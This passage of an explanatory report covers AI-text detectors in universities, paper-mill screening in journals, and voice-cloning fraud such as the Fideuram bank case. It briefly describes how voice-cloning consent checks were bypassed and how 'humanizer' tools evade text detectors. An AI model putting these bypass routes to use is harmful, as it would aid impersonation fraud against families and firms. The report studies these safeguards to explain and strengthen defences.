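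Some staff objected to the cancellation. A post in the university's faculty forum, *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, argued that they used the detector as a prompt to compare a submission with the student's earlier work, and that the university was abolishing the tool because of a use it had already banned. This argument is sound under the decision rule above, because a closer look at an essay does almost no harm to an innocent student, so even a mediocre flag can justify one. However, some instructors accused students on the basis of a flag alone.

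Turnitin's own guide warns against using a score as the sole basis for action against a student. Goldbach adds that universities that rely on the score alone can lose in court. Local News Matters reports that the California State University system still spent an extra $163,000 on Turnitin's AI detector in 2025.

### Newer detectors

Defenders of detection reply that these complaints are out of date. In *Yes, AI detection can be accurate*, Pangram argues for its own product, citing findings by the economists Jabarian and Imas. They ran four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels and restaurant reviews, and on AI versions of the same passages. They chose each detector's threshold to suit these texts, so the results show the detectors at their best.

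Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages by 99 well-known writers. Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram on 5,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT existed (*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, 2026). Some journals and conferences now use Pangram to screen manuscripts.

The closest test to student work is Isley, Gaebler and Goel's *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), which examined 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so any essay from 2020 to 2022 that a detector labels as AI-written is almost certainly a false positive. The researchers found no higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test.

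The detectors in these tests are commercial products, except for RoBERTa, an open-source model that Jabarian and Imas included. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 by non-native English writers. One detector flagged none of the manuscripts and another flagged all.

| Test | Human-written texts | Detector | Wrongly flagged |
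|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages in six genres | Pangram | 0 to 0.8%, depending on genre |
| | | GPTZero | 0 to 2.4% |
| | | RoBERTa, an open-source model | 31 to 78% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages by established writers | Pangram, GPTZero | 0% |
| | | Originality.ai | 4%, mostly fiction |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 scientific abstracts | Pangram | 0.02% (one abstract) |
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays, 2020 to 2022 | GPTZero | 0.1 to 0.3% of essays |
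| Park and colleagues | Manuscripts by non-native writers | 13 public detectors | 0 to 100% |

Finding no errors in a small sample does not mean that the true error rate is zero. Zero errors in 495 independent passages would still be compatible with a rate of about 0.6 per cent, and Epoch's passages were not fully independent, because each author supplied five. The result of one error in 5,000 is more informative, with an upper confidence limit of 0.11 per cent.

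With f = 0.02%, and the same 10,000 essays and detection rate as before, the university would wrongly flag about two students instead of 95, and precision would exceed 99%. Washington State's 1,485 wrong flags would fall to about 30. Even at the bank's base rate of 1 in 5,000, about half the flags would be right.

Cheating may also be far more common than 5 per cent. GPTZero labelled 29 per cent of the 2025 admissions essays as AI-written, although the programme forbade AI, and 56 per cent of applicants had at least one such essay. With a false positive rate of 0.3 per cent, at most about one flag in a hundred would be wrong. The defenders are right that the base-rate objection is now much weaker when the best detectors are used to distinguish text a person wrote unaided from text a machine wrote.

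Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work* reported that Turnitin declined to let its service be tested. None of the tests in the table covers Turnitin, though it is the product that most of these universities were arguing about. Errors accumulate over a degree. If errors are independent, a student who submits 40 honest essays to a detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent has about a one in three chance of at least one false flag. At a rate of 0.02 per cent, the chance is under 1 per cent. If errors instead depend on a writer's style, fewer students receive false flags, but those students receive them repeatedly.

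Detectors with low false positive rates also miss many AI-written texts. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 language models rewrite scientific abstracts, and Pangram labelled between 6.5 and 79.8 per cent of the rewrites as human, depending on the model. An institution might respond by adding a detector for each new model. The two researchers simulated this with 23 detectors, each set to a false positive rate of 1 per cent, and flagged an abstract if any detector did. They caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 11.9 per cent of the human abstracts. If 5 per cent of texts were misuse, fewer than a third of the flags would be correct.

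### Text that a person wrote and AI edited

Many students write an essay themselves and then have a chatbot improve the English. Whether this is misuse depends on the course's rules, which the detector has no access to. If the course allows it, a flag is a false positive, but false positive rates measured only on wholly human text don't include these cases.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran Pangram and GPTZero on published abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Neither flagged any of the originals. After the AI model Gemini 3 Flash had refined the prose, Pangram flagged 64 per cent and GPTZero 38 per cent. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80 and 49 per cent. The prompt asked Gemini to make the text sound more human and to change at least something, so correcting only the grammar might trigger fewer flags. But Du and Koga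 (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, describe a similar result from another group, in which detectors correctly classed 97 to 100 per cent of human-written letters but flagged 75 to 85 per cent of them once ChatGPT had polished them.

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 essays are fully generated, and that students wrote another 2,000 themselves and polished them with AI, as their course allows. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the generated essays flags 450 of them. If it flags polished essays at the 64 per cent rate that Karr and colleagues measured, it also flags 1,280 of those. Only 26 per cent of the flagged essays are then fully generated, even if the detector makes almost no mistakes on the 7,500 essays that students wrote unaided.

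Some detectors have a "mixed" category for such cases. A university would need this label to distinguish polishing from ghostwriting, but it produces many more false positives than the plain "AI-written" verdict. Pangram labelled at most 0.1 per cent of the admissions essays from before ChatGPT as AI-written, but the figure rose to between 1.4 and 2.8 per cent when Isley and colleagues also counted mixed verdicts. Because each person submitted several essays, this affected between 6 and 12 per cent of applicants.

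Students who mean to deceive can buy a "humanizer", software that rewrites generated text so that detectors miss it. When Karr and colleagues ran their AI rewrites through one called Undetectable AI, fewer than 4 per cent were still flagged. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had found the detector Pangram robust to a different humanizer, StealthGPT, so the result depends on the product and the date. If Karr and colleagues are right about current tools, a student who openly polishes an honest essay with AI is more likely to be flagged than one who disguises a generated essay. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the disguised text still made sense, and a student who submits a poor enough rewrite might lose marks anyway.

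Human editing can also change how often detectors wrongly flag a text. Park and colleagues compared manuscripts before and after professional editors corrected the English. After editing, the share wrongly flagged rose from 25 to 32 per cent with one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, but fell from 17 to 8 per cent with another, MAGE.

### Second opinions

An instructor might check a flagged essay with a second detector, but how much this helps depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Early detectors often made the same ones. In the 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, all seven detectors wrongly flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays. Their false positive rates averaged 61 per cent, so if their errors had been independent, all seven would be expected to flag about three essays at most. For the students who wrote those 18, each further check would have added to the apparent evidence against them.

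More recent detectors sometimes disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles, and they gave the same verdict on 88 per cent. In nearly all the other cases, Pangram flagged AI use and GPTZero did not. The researchers did not know which articles had been written with AI, so these figures do not show which detector was right.

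People are a poor second check if they have only the text. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, human raters judged 30 texts that people had written without AI. They identified five correctly, called 12 a mixture and attributed 13 to AI. The admissions officers whom Isley and colleagues tested did better. Given one AI essay and one human essay, they would have rated the AI essay more suspicious about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Davis notes that people who use AI regularly are better at this than novices, but that even experts can wrongly suspect 4 per cent or more of human texts.

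Evidence that does not depend on writing style is more likely to be independent of the detector's result. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation of the work. Suppose that, among the university's 545 flagged essays, 80 per cent of the cheats and 10 per cent of the honest students cannot explain their essay convincingly in a conversation. That leaves 360 cheats and about ten innocent students, a precision of 97 per cent, which is above the 91 per cent that the university required to fail a student. Both rates are guesses, and the rate for honest students could be much higher among those who are nervous or still learning English.

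## How do journals screen for paper mills, and what have they caught?

A journal editor has more evidence than an instructor who sees only a finished essay. A manuscript comes with an author list, figures and references, and the editor can also ask for the original data. Journals screen for paper mills mostly by searching this material for known signs that a mill produced it.

### How a paper mill works

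A paper mill writes up a study that may never have taken place, submits it to journals and sells places on the author list. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes how mills are thought to work. To write quickly, they probably use templates in which only the technical terms change. They fabricate experiments, retouch or reuse figures, and often cite their own earlier papers. They may send one manuscript to several journals at once, and some appear to bribe editors.

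Paper mills' customers are researchers who need publications for their careers. *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (Abalkina, 2021) investigated a Russia-based mill whose customers included more than 800 scholars from at least 39 countries. Prices can depend on the journal's impact factor, the average number of citations its recent articles receive.

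Paper mills don't need generative AI. Investigators first reported them in the 2010s. By the end of 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, the journal *RSC Advances* had retracted (formally withdrawn) 68 papers that shared common templates, and the publisher SAGE had retracted 122 for manipulation associated with mills. AI makes such papers cheaper to produce and removes some of the traces that older methods left.

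Scancar and colleagues cite estimates that paper mills account for about 3 per cent of papers in biology and medicine, and for between 2 and 46 per cent of the manuscripts that journals receive. The same screening flag is therefore much more likely to be right at a journal that receives many paper-mill manuscripts than at one that receives few.

### Authors, reviewers and duplicate submissions

Editors can check whether an author's email address belongs to the stated university and whether the authors have worked in the field before. Requests to add or replace authors after submission are a warning sign, because a mill may still be selling places on the author list. In 2021, the journal *Bioengineered* began investigating a spike in submissions and in such requests. *Elsevier journal retracts 100+ papers for authorship issues, editor conflicts of interest* (2026), an article on the news site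 Retraction Watch, reports 165 retractions this year at *Science of the Total Environment*, most of them for suspicious authorship changes or editors' conflicts of interest.

Reviewers and editors may be part of the fraud. Guest editors run the special issues of many journals, and Retraction Watch's *Biology journal pulls 100+ articles and counting from special issues* describes coordinated manipulation of peer review in the special issues of one Elsevier journal, which has retracted 120 papers since June. An identity check on authors would not have caught this manipulation. Retraction Watch's *Computing journal retracts 13 papers, including four from past EIC* (2026) reports that four of the 13 papers *Computers in Biology and Medicine* retracted in October were by its former editor-in-chief.

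Bought authorship also leaves a pattern across papers, because the buyers have often never worked together. Porter and McIntosh (2024), in *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises*, looked for this pattern by mapping who had published with whom. Their method needs several papers before it can recognise a network, whereas software that reads the text can flag the first paper. Once the network is known, the method immediately identifies any author who joins it. The method is more likely to miss papers with few authors, and a genuine researcher who contributes to one large international project and never works with the group again can look suspicious.

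Submissions are confidential, so a journal cannot tell from its own files that a manuscript is also under review elsewhere. Publishers have set up the STM Integrity Hub through their trade association to compare submissions and pool warning signs. Pooling also helps against fraudulent networks like the one described in *Beyond Retractions* (2026), whose members cited one another and acknowledged a fake funder. If such a network spreads its papers over many journals, each editor may see too few to notice the pattern.

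### Reused images

Much of the evidence in biomedical papers is images. A western blot, for example, shows proteins as dark horizontal bands, with a darker band meaning more protein. In traditional image fraud, someone reuses a blot from another experiment, perhaps after rotating it, or splices together pieces of several.

Software that searches for reused images picks out distinctive points in each picture, such as the corner of a band or a speck of dirt. It describes the area around each point in numbers that stay much the same when someone rotates, resizes or brightens the picture, then looks for matching numbers elsewhere in the manuscript or in a database of published figures. A single match is weak evidence, but if dozens of points match and one rotation or shift lines them all up, the two pictures almost certainly share an origin. To find splicing, software looks for abrupt changes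 in the background noise or in the traces of file compression.

These searches find real problems. *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data* (Hartung, Reuter and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2016 survey that found inappropriately reused images in 3.8 per cent of 20,621 articles. *Ceramics International* retracted 56 papers this year on grounds that included image overlap (Retraction Watch, *Ceramics journal pulls dozens of papers flagged for integrity concerns*, 2026). Editors have to ask for an explanation when they find an overlap, because an author who handles dozens of similar pictures may paste one in twice by mistake.

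### Newly generated images

A search for duplicates can't catch a newly generated blot, because there is no original to find. It also can't catch a genuine blot that a mill made and then altered, if nobody has published the original. In both cases the editor has to judge the image without a comparison, either by eye or with a detector that estimates whether AI made it.

Four independent tests from 2025 and 2026 measured how well this works. *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers* (Gosselin, 2025) tested three free online detectors. *SciFigDetect* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) built a large collection of scientific figures and AI imitations of them. *GAN-Blot* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a generator specifically for western blots. *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes* (Luo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used ChatGPT Images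 2.0 to change what genuine images appeared to show, then asked 24 researchers with doctorates and peer-review experience to find the altered ones.

| Test | Images | Who or what judged them | Fakes caught | Genuine images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gosselin | 48 generated and 48 genuine blots | Three free detectors | 19 to 96% | 13 to 58% |
| Hu and colleagues | 150,807 generated and 72,965 genuine figures | Nine general detectors | 0.2 to 15% | 0 to 11% |
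| Shao and colleagues | 2,000 generated and 2,000 genuine blots | Six general detectors | 0 to 31% | 0 to 34% |
| Luo and colleagues | 52 altered and 52 genuine images | 24 researchers | 38.5% | 38.5% |

The researchers in Luo and colleagues' test were exactly as likely to reject a genuine image as an altered one, so they did no better than chance. The test included only successful forgeries, but each took just five to ten tries on average. The best of three commercial detectors would score an altered image as more suspicious than a genuine one about 79 per cent of the time.

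Some detectors in the table have very few false positives, but only because they classify nearly everything as genuine. Five of Hu and colleagues' nine detectors caught less than 3 per cent of the generated figures. Others wrongly flag many genuine images. Effort, one of the detectors that Shao and colleagues ran, flagged 18 per cent of their generated blots and 29 per cent of the genuine ones taken from publications, so a flag from Effort is weak evidence that a blot is genuine.

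Gosselin calculated that, with such error rates, at most 19 per cent of any detector's flags would be correct if one in ten of the blots an editor checked were generated, and only about 1 per cent if one in 200 were. Cropping the blots from four lanes to two reduced one detector's false positives from 22 to 4 out of 48, but raised the number of fakes it missed from 2 to 20.

These failures occurred because most of the detectors were trained on photographs of faces and scenes, which don't look like blots. Shao and colleagues point out that genuine blots can also have the smooth backgrounds, faint bands and blurred edges that look artificial to the eye.

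Training detectors on scientific images helps, but the benefit may not carry over to images from a different generator. After Hu and colleagues trained the detector Effort on figures from Google's Nano Banana, it was 98 per cent accurate on figures from that generator but only 28 per cent accurate on GPT-generated ones. Publishers such as Springer Nature pay for Proofig and ImageTwin. Shao and colleagues submitted a small set of their generated blots to both platforms, and neither flagged any as AI-generated. Shao and colleagues call this a limited trial, so the accuracy of the tools publishers use on generated images remains largely unknown.

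### Odd phrases and false references

To get copied text past plagiarism detectors, some mills ran it through software that replaces words with synonyms. The software also replaced technical terms, producing what are known as tortured phrases. One paper contained "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes" instead of smart grids and smart homes, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026). IOP Publishing retracted that paper and others from three conference series, nearly 100 papers in all, although the figures for the individual series add up to 80.

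Tortured phrases are useful evidence because an editor can read them and ask the author to explain. Porter and McIntosh noticed that papers containing them became rarer in 2022, and suggested that either publishers had begun to screen for them or mills had changed their methods. A mill that now uses a chatbot to paraphrase has little reason to produce such phrases. Some journals have added AI-text detectors, but these can't show whether the experiment took place.

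References give journals something firmer to check. Mills cite their own papers, partly because customers also pay for citations, so an unusual cluster of references can point to a mill. Irrelevant citations were among the grounds for the *Computers in Biology and Medicine* retractions. Software can also check whether each cited work exists. In *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited 2,471,758 biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026 this way and found that fabricated references appear to be increasing (Practical Neurology). CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that they want publishers to make the check routine and apply it to papers already in print. The check rarely flags a real reference as fake, but it flags many papers that did not come from mills, because it also catches careless authors who trusted a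 chatbot's bibliography.

### Raw data and human review

Luo and colleagues propose that journals require the original, uncropped images at submission, such as the full membrane of a blot, and inspect the files' metadata. They also want reviewers to look for biological errors, such as a band at the wrong molecular weight, instead of visual flaws. Hartung and colleagues had argued in 2024 that an original file with its metadata is much harder to fake than a picture alone, and that requiring it seems to deter fraud. They want journals to collect the files before publication, since authors may no longer have them years later.

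A mill could also generate a raw image, but the image would have to agree with the published figure, the measurements and the dates. The demand also takes up honest authors' time, particularly if a former colleague did the experiment.

An editor finally has to weigh these signals, most of which have innocent explanations. Peer reviewers are badly placed to do this alone because they see one manuscript at a time. Hartung and colleagues also observe that a paper often combines several techniques, so its reviewers may not include an expert in the technique behind a false image.

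### The cancer-paper screening study

Scancar and colleagues tested whether the templates of paper mills are visible in titles and abstracts alone. They trained BERT, a language model often used to classify text, on 2,202 cancer papers that Retraction Watch's database lists as retracted paper mill products and 2,202 controls that they presumed genuine. A third of the controls came from Sweden, Finland and Norway, which had no recorded paper mill retractions in cancer research, and another third from four leading journals. Most of the rest were highly cited papers from Taiwan. Only 101 of the controls were by authors at Chinese institutions, all in those four journals.

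The model scored each sentence of a title and abstract and averaged the scores. The researchers set a high threshold for flagging papers to limit false positives, and tested the model on papers outside its training data. A second test used papers that independent experts had listed because of manipulated images.

| Test set | Mill papers flagged | Controls wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction Watch papers and controls | 239 of 276 (87%) | 12 of 275 (4.4%) |
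| Experts' list and new controls | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) | 27 of 3,100 (0.9%) |

The model also flagged 72 per cent of 873 papers that earlier studies had criticised for wrong gene sequences or doubtful cell lines. It had no access to that information, so the result is some independent evidence that it can detect poor or fraudulent work.

The researchers then applied it to 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024, and it flagged 261,245, or 9.87 per cent. The share rose from around 1 per cent in the early 2000s to more than 15 per cent in the early 2020s. In the top tenth of journals by impact factor, it passed 10 per cent in 2022. The annual number of flagged papers peaked that year and then fell slightly. Scancar and colleagues suggest that publishers and researchers may be fighting back, that mills may have adopted new templates since the rise of AI, or that PubMed, the database they used,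 may not have finished listing recent papers.

A flag means that a title and abstract resemble those of retracted papers. Scancar and colleagues say that it isn't an accusation of misconduct and that the resemblance can have innocent causes. For example, a mill may have copied the wording of a genuine study, or a genuine author may have unknowingly imitated a mill paper. The model cannot identify which features led to a flag. Its training labels are also uncertain because they rely on publishers' stated reasons for retractions, and publishers investigate with varying care.

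Many flags must also be wrong. The researchers estimate that about 30 per cent are, assuming that 10 per cent of cancer papers come from mills. The estimate is sensitive to the false positive rate, which differed fivefold between their two tests. At most 9 per cent of the 261,245 flags, or about 23,000 papers, would be wrong at the lower rate, and at most 44 per cent, or about 115,000, at the higher rate.

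The false-positive rate could be higher still, because the controls were unusually good papers. A routine but honest study from an ordinary hospital may look much more like a mill product than an article in *Cell* does. This matters most for China, where the model flagged 36 per cent of papers, compared with 2 per cent in the United States. Scancar and colleagues suggest that the model does not over-flag Chinese papers, because authors at Chinese institutions wrote 90 per cent of the mill papers it missed, compared with 47 per cent of the validation papers overall. But half of the validation papers were controls, mostly from other countries, so Chinese authors must have written around 90 per cent of the mill papers too. The comparison is therefore of little use for estimating how often the model flags honest papers from China. That would take a large set of ordinary Chinese papers known to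 be genuine.

Three journals of a major publisher now use the model. Human editors make every decision, with other tools to help them, and never reject a submission based on the model alone.

### What journals have retracted

The largest clean-up so far followed Wiley's purchase of the publisher Hindawi. Scancar and colleagues report that Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected paper mill papers and closed 19 journals over two years. This year's retractions are smaller and involve several publishers. Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026) covers the case where mill activity is most explicitly suspected.

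| Journal or series | Retracted in 2026 | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| *Science of the Total Environment* | 165 by September | Authorship changes, editors' conflicts of interest |
| *International Journal of Biological Macromolecules* | 120 since June | Manipulated peer review |
| *Bioengineered* | 119 in October | Suspected paper mill activity and other concerns |
| Three IOP conference series | Nearly 100 | Tortured phrases |
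| *Ceramics International* | 56 by August | Image overlap, doubtful data, authorship changes |
| *Computers in Biology and Medicine* | 13 in October | Authorship changes, irrelevant citations |

The *Computers in Biology and Medicine* papers, published from 2019 to 2023, were in print for three to seven years before retraction. Nearly all the *Biological Macromolecules* papers were from 2024 and 2025, so they were in print for one or two years. At *Bioengineered*, five years passed between the journal's first suspicions and October's retractions. In the meantime, the science sleuth René Aquarius led an outside analysis of the journal, and Clarivate removed it from Web of Science, a widely used index of journals. The publisher stopped accepting new submissions in July 2025 to concentrate on the investigation.

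Retractions measure what screening missed at submission. The number of manuscripts that editors stopped before publication would better measure its success, but journals rarely release it.

Retracting a paper late does not undo the use others have already made of it. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an August analysis of nearly 2,000 papers with at least one author who claimed to belong to the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network, the subject of *Beyond Retractions*. The network is an authorship-for-sale scheme whose name began to appear on papers in 2019 and which Retraction Watch exposed in 2022. The analysis found that patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cite these papers. A citation does not show that a guideline's advice depended on the paper, and the affiliation alone does not prove that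 the data were false, but a doctor who follows the guideline has no practical way to check either.

### What the image generator can know

A lecturer who wants a slide and a paper mill that wants data for an invented experiment could get the same western blot from an image generator. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026), which deals with chest X-rays, defines synthetic evidence by the combination of the pixels, the claim about where the image came from, and its declared use. Artificial X-rays can be useful for training diagnostic software, but they are deceptive when submitted to an archive as records of real patients.

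A journal is in a much better position than an image generator to check a paper mill's claim about an image. The mill makes that claim in the caption, after the image is generated, so the generator never receives it. The journal receives the claim in writing and can ask for the records behind it.

The purpose of some requests is clear from their wording, as in Luo and colleagues' example, "preserve the background and reverse the protein trend". Few honest people need a genuine result reversed, apart from those testing detectors, so a host could refuse such edits with little effect on honest users. The mill could then describe the picture it wants without mentioning the original, or run its own model. Hartung and colleagues used Stable Diffusion and only 15 genuine pictures to make tissue images that students with relevant training often mistook for real ones. A host might still notice an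 account that orders hundreds of blots.

### Honest authors and displaced fraud

It is hard to find well-documented cases of a screening tool wrongly stopping honest authors. This is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because journals handle submissions in confidence and an author may never learn that software contributed to a rejection. The journals piloting the cancer model do not tell authors when it flags their papers, so that mills cannot adapt their templates. A wrongly flagged author therefore cannot respond unless the editor asks.

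Measures against whole groups of papers affect honest authors more visibly. *Bioengineered* placed an "under investigation" notice on more than 1,000 articles in 2025, and any sound papers among them carry the notice until the publisher clears them. Their authors also lost the benefit of publishing in an indexed journal. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) report that papers based on open health datasets have increased sharply, probably due in part to formulaic, AI-assisted work, and that many are misleading or biologically implausible. Publishers have responded by discouraging submissions that use such data. Like a developer who refuses a whole category of requests, they also turn away researchers with good reasons to use it, including those who cannot afford to collect their own.

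Hartung and colleagues cite research showing that journals that introduced image screening accepted fewer manuscripts with problematic images. This does not show that there is less fraud overall, because a rejected paper can still be submitted elsewhere. The small fall in flagged cancer papers after 2022 does not show it either, since Scancar and colleagues give three competing explanations for the fall.

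It is not clear that fraud has moved to weaker journals. The share of papers flagged in the leading cancer journals was still rising in 2022, though it remained below the share for all journals. However, mills are thought to return to journals that have accepted their work before, which would lead them to journals with poor checks.

There is stronger evidence that mills have changed their methods. Tortured phrases became rare around the time publishers began screening for them. A mill worried about image checks can now generate a new blot or avoid images altogether, for example with a formulaic analysis of an open health dataset, which uses real data and needs no photographs.

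## What stops a fraud carried out with a cloned voice?

Someone who answers a call from a supposed relative or employer may have only minutes to judge it, whereas a journal editor can take weeks over a suspicious manuscript. It would be safer to stop the fraud earlier, at the service that clones the voice. Voice companies also have an advantage over chatbot developers, who have no way to know whether an email will be used for fraud, because they can ask the speaker for permission.

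### Consent checks

In March 2025 the American non-profit Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning products. Its researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available audio, as a fraudster would. Brookman (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Justin Brookman* that this was easy with ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. These four only required users to declare, usually by ticking a box, that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI made customers speak a specific phrase first. Descript, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo opened accounts for anyone who gave a name or an email address.

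Resemble AI required users to record audio live instead of uploading a file, but according to NBC Miami, the testers got around this by playing a recording from a computer. That left Descript as the only one of the six tested with a somewhat effective safeguard.

Descript asks the customer to record a consent statement. For such a check to work, the service has to use speech recognition to check that the words match the statement, and compare voices to check that the speaker is the person in the sample. If a fraudster submits Daniel's holiday video as the recording, the words won't match, and if he reads the statement himself, the voice won't match. Consumer Reports recommends a unique script, which would also stop someone from reusing an old recording of the statement.

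However, a fraudster can clone Daniel's voice with a less careful service and have the clone read the statement. NBC Miami describes this as the one practical way to falsify Descript's check, and IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) relays Consumer Reports' view that the check is easy to bypass. Anyone who can do this already has a clone, so one company's strict check does little to protect Daniel while its competitors are lax. The statement also can't show whether Daniel understood what he was agreeing to, or what the clone will say later.

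Requiring customers to read a statement aloud also stops some honest ones. Voice cloning benefits people with disabilities, among others, but someone who has lost her speech cannot read the statement, even if old recordings would be enough to rebuild her voice. A company could have its staff handle such requests. Consumer Reports suggests that companies consider supervising cloning in general.

It also recommends collecting credit card details, so that investigators can trace a fraudulent clip to a customer, and blocking phrases that are common in scams. A phrase filter could catch a request for bail money, but it could miss a cloned lawyer's voice discussing a transfer, because that sounds like ordinary business.

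### What companies and regulators have changed

Speechify now shows customers a script to read. Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), dated July and addressed to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general, alleges that the company does not check whether they read it. Speechify accepted an unrelated recording that the complainants played instead. The service also read out a grandchild's plea for $5,000 bail, in what they call a "breathless, panicked voice", and reproduced the false Biden message from the 2024 New Hampshire primary. The complaint comes from an advocacy group, but anyone with an account can repeat the tests. If the allegations are right, the script does not verify consent.

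ElevenLabs has a classifier that recognises speech from its own system, can trace a clip to the account that made it, and blocks the cloning of some political figures around elections, according to the blog post *The Three-Second Theft* by SmarterArticles (2026). The post notes that most of these measures help only after a fraud. Tracing may still deter customers who paid with their own cards.

Regulators have moved slowly. The Federal Communications Commission banned robocalls with AI-generated voices after the Biden calls, but that rule is unlikely to deter a fraudster who phones one family at a time. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* asks the FTC to investigate voice-cloning companies and to resume work on a rule against impersonating individuals. Some states, including Tennessee, Pennsylvania and Washington, have passed laws against unauthorised AI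 impersonation. The Consumer Federation of America argues that Speechify's conduct violates these laws, and that general consumer protection law already forbids offering a safeguard that does not work.

### The Fideuram case

The Italian private bank Fideuram, part of the Intesa Sanpaolo group, lost tens of millions of euros this year to a fraud that used a cloned voice. The most detailed accounts come from the newspaper *Corriere della Sera* and unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. Both banks declined to comment.

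According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message in February, apparently from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller with the voice of a senior lawyer then confirmed the instruction. Molesini had his finance department send €95 million abroad, mainly to China and Hong Kong.

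The request was plausible. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) explains that the amount was normal for such a deal at a bank managing €450 billion, and that the false chief executive claimed technical problems kept Intesa from acting directly. Molesini also knew the lawyer personally, and familiarity with the lawyer's voice seems to have made the fraud more convincing.

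| Step | Control that could have acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp message in the chief executive's name | A call to the chief executive on a known number | The chairman believed the message |
| Call in the lawyer's cloned voice | A consent check at the voice service, or a call back to the law firm | The chairman recognised the voice |
| Emails in the law firm's name, with account details | Confirming the accounts with the firm | The bank used the details |
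| Order to the finance director | A second approver who checks with Intesa | The finance director carried out the order |
| Transfers leave Fideuram | A delay for large payments to new accounts | Internal controls raised the alarm afterwards |
| Money reaches foreign banks | A freeze by the receiving bank | Banks in China and Portugal stopped about €53 million |
| Conversion into cryptocurrency | Checks by the exchange | Some €36 million is still missing |

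The sums in the last two rows add up to €89 million, about €6 million short of the total. il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) gives the Chinese recovery as "more than" €40 million and the missing amount as "at least" €36 million, with another €13 million seized in Portugal. Rounding and minimum figures may account for the gap.

Two people were involved in sending the money, but only the chairman had any contact with the supposed lawyer and chief executive. The finance director acted on the chairman's word and so repeated the mistake. A second approval adds protection only if the approver confirms the request independently and is free to refuse a superior.

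The fraudsters used the voice to confirm a request that had arrived by other means. Il Post describes a similar $25 million fraud in Hong Kong in 2024, in which an employee distrusted a message about a confidential transaction until a video conference with a fake finance chief reassured them. In both cases the fraudsters supplied the confirmation as well as the request.

Fideuram's controls did limit the loss. The bank noticed irregularities quickly and alerted other banks and the authorities, which recovered about 56 per cent of the money. The FBI, making similar requests, froze 58 per cent of the money at stake in its 3,900 domestic and international cases in 2025. Victims reported those cases in time for the FBI to attempt a freeze, so the share for all such fraud is probably lower.

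### The false defence minister

A year earlier, fraudsters impersonated Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, to try to get money from some of the country's richest people, including Giorgio Armani and Prada's co-founder Patrizio Bertelli. People posing as his staff rang first, and then a voice like his asked for money to free kidnapped journalists, promising that the Bank of Italy would repay it. Reuters' *Italian businessman loses €1m to scammers using AI-generated voice* (2025) reports that only Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, was believed to have paid. He sent nearly €1 million in two transfers, and the police found the money in a Dutch account and froze it.

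*Italian tycoons attacked by fake defence minister in alleged AI scam* (AI Incident Database, 2025) reports that many of the targets were suspicious at once. The request was more unusual than the one Molesini received, since ministers do not normally ask fashion designers to pay ransoms. With so many targets, the fraud was also likely to come to light. Crosetto learned of it when a businessman who had sent money contacted him, and he then issued a public warning. The fraudsters in the Fideuram case, by contrast, approached one man with a request that suited his job.

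The recoveries also differed. The police found Moratti's money in one account, while part of Fideuram's passed through a network of accounts and into cryptocurrency. Two cases are too few to say which difference mattered most, and nobody knows how many similar attempts failed without becoming public.

The story of the minister and the hostages is older than voice cloning. About a decade earlier, a man claiming to be the French defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, made a similar request to more than 150 business and public figures. Most of them recognised the deception, but the fraudsters still collected $85 million.

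### Calling back and checking the number

The simplest defence is to hang up and ring the supposed caller on a number the victim already has. A faked caller number doesn't help the fraudster, because it changes only what appears on the victim's screen. The new call reaches the real person, so this works equally well against a human impostor and a synthetic voice.

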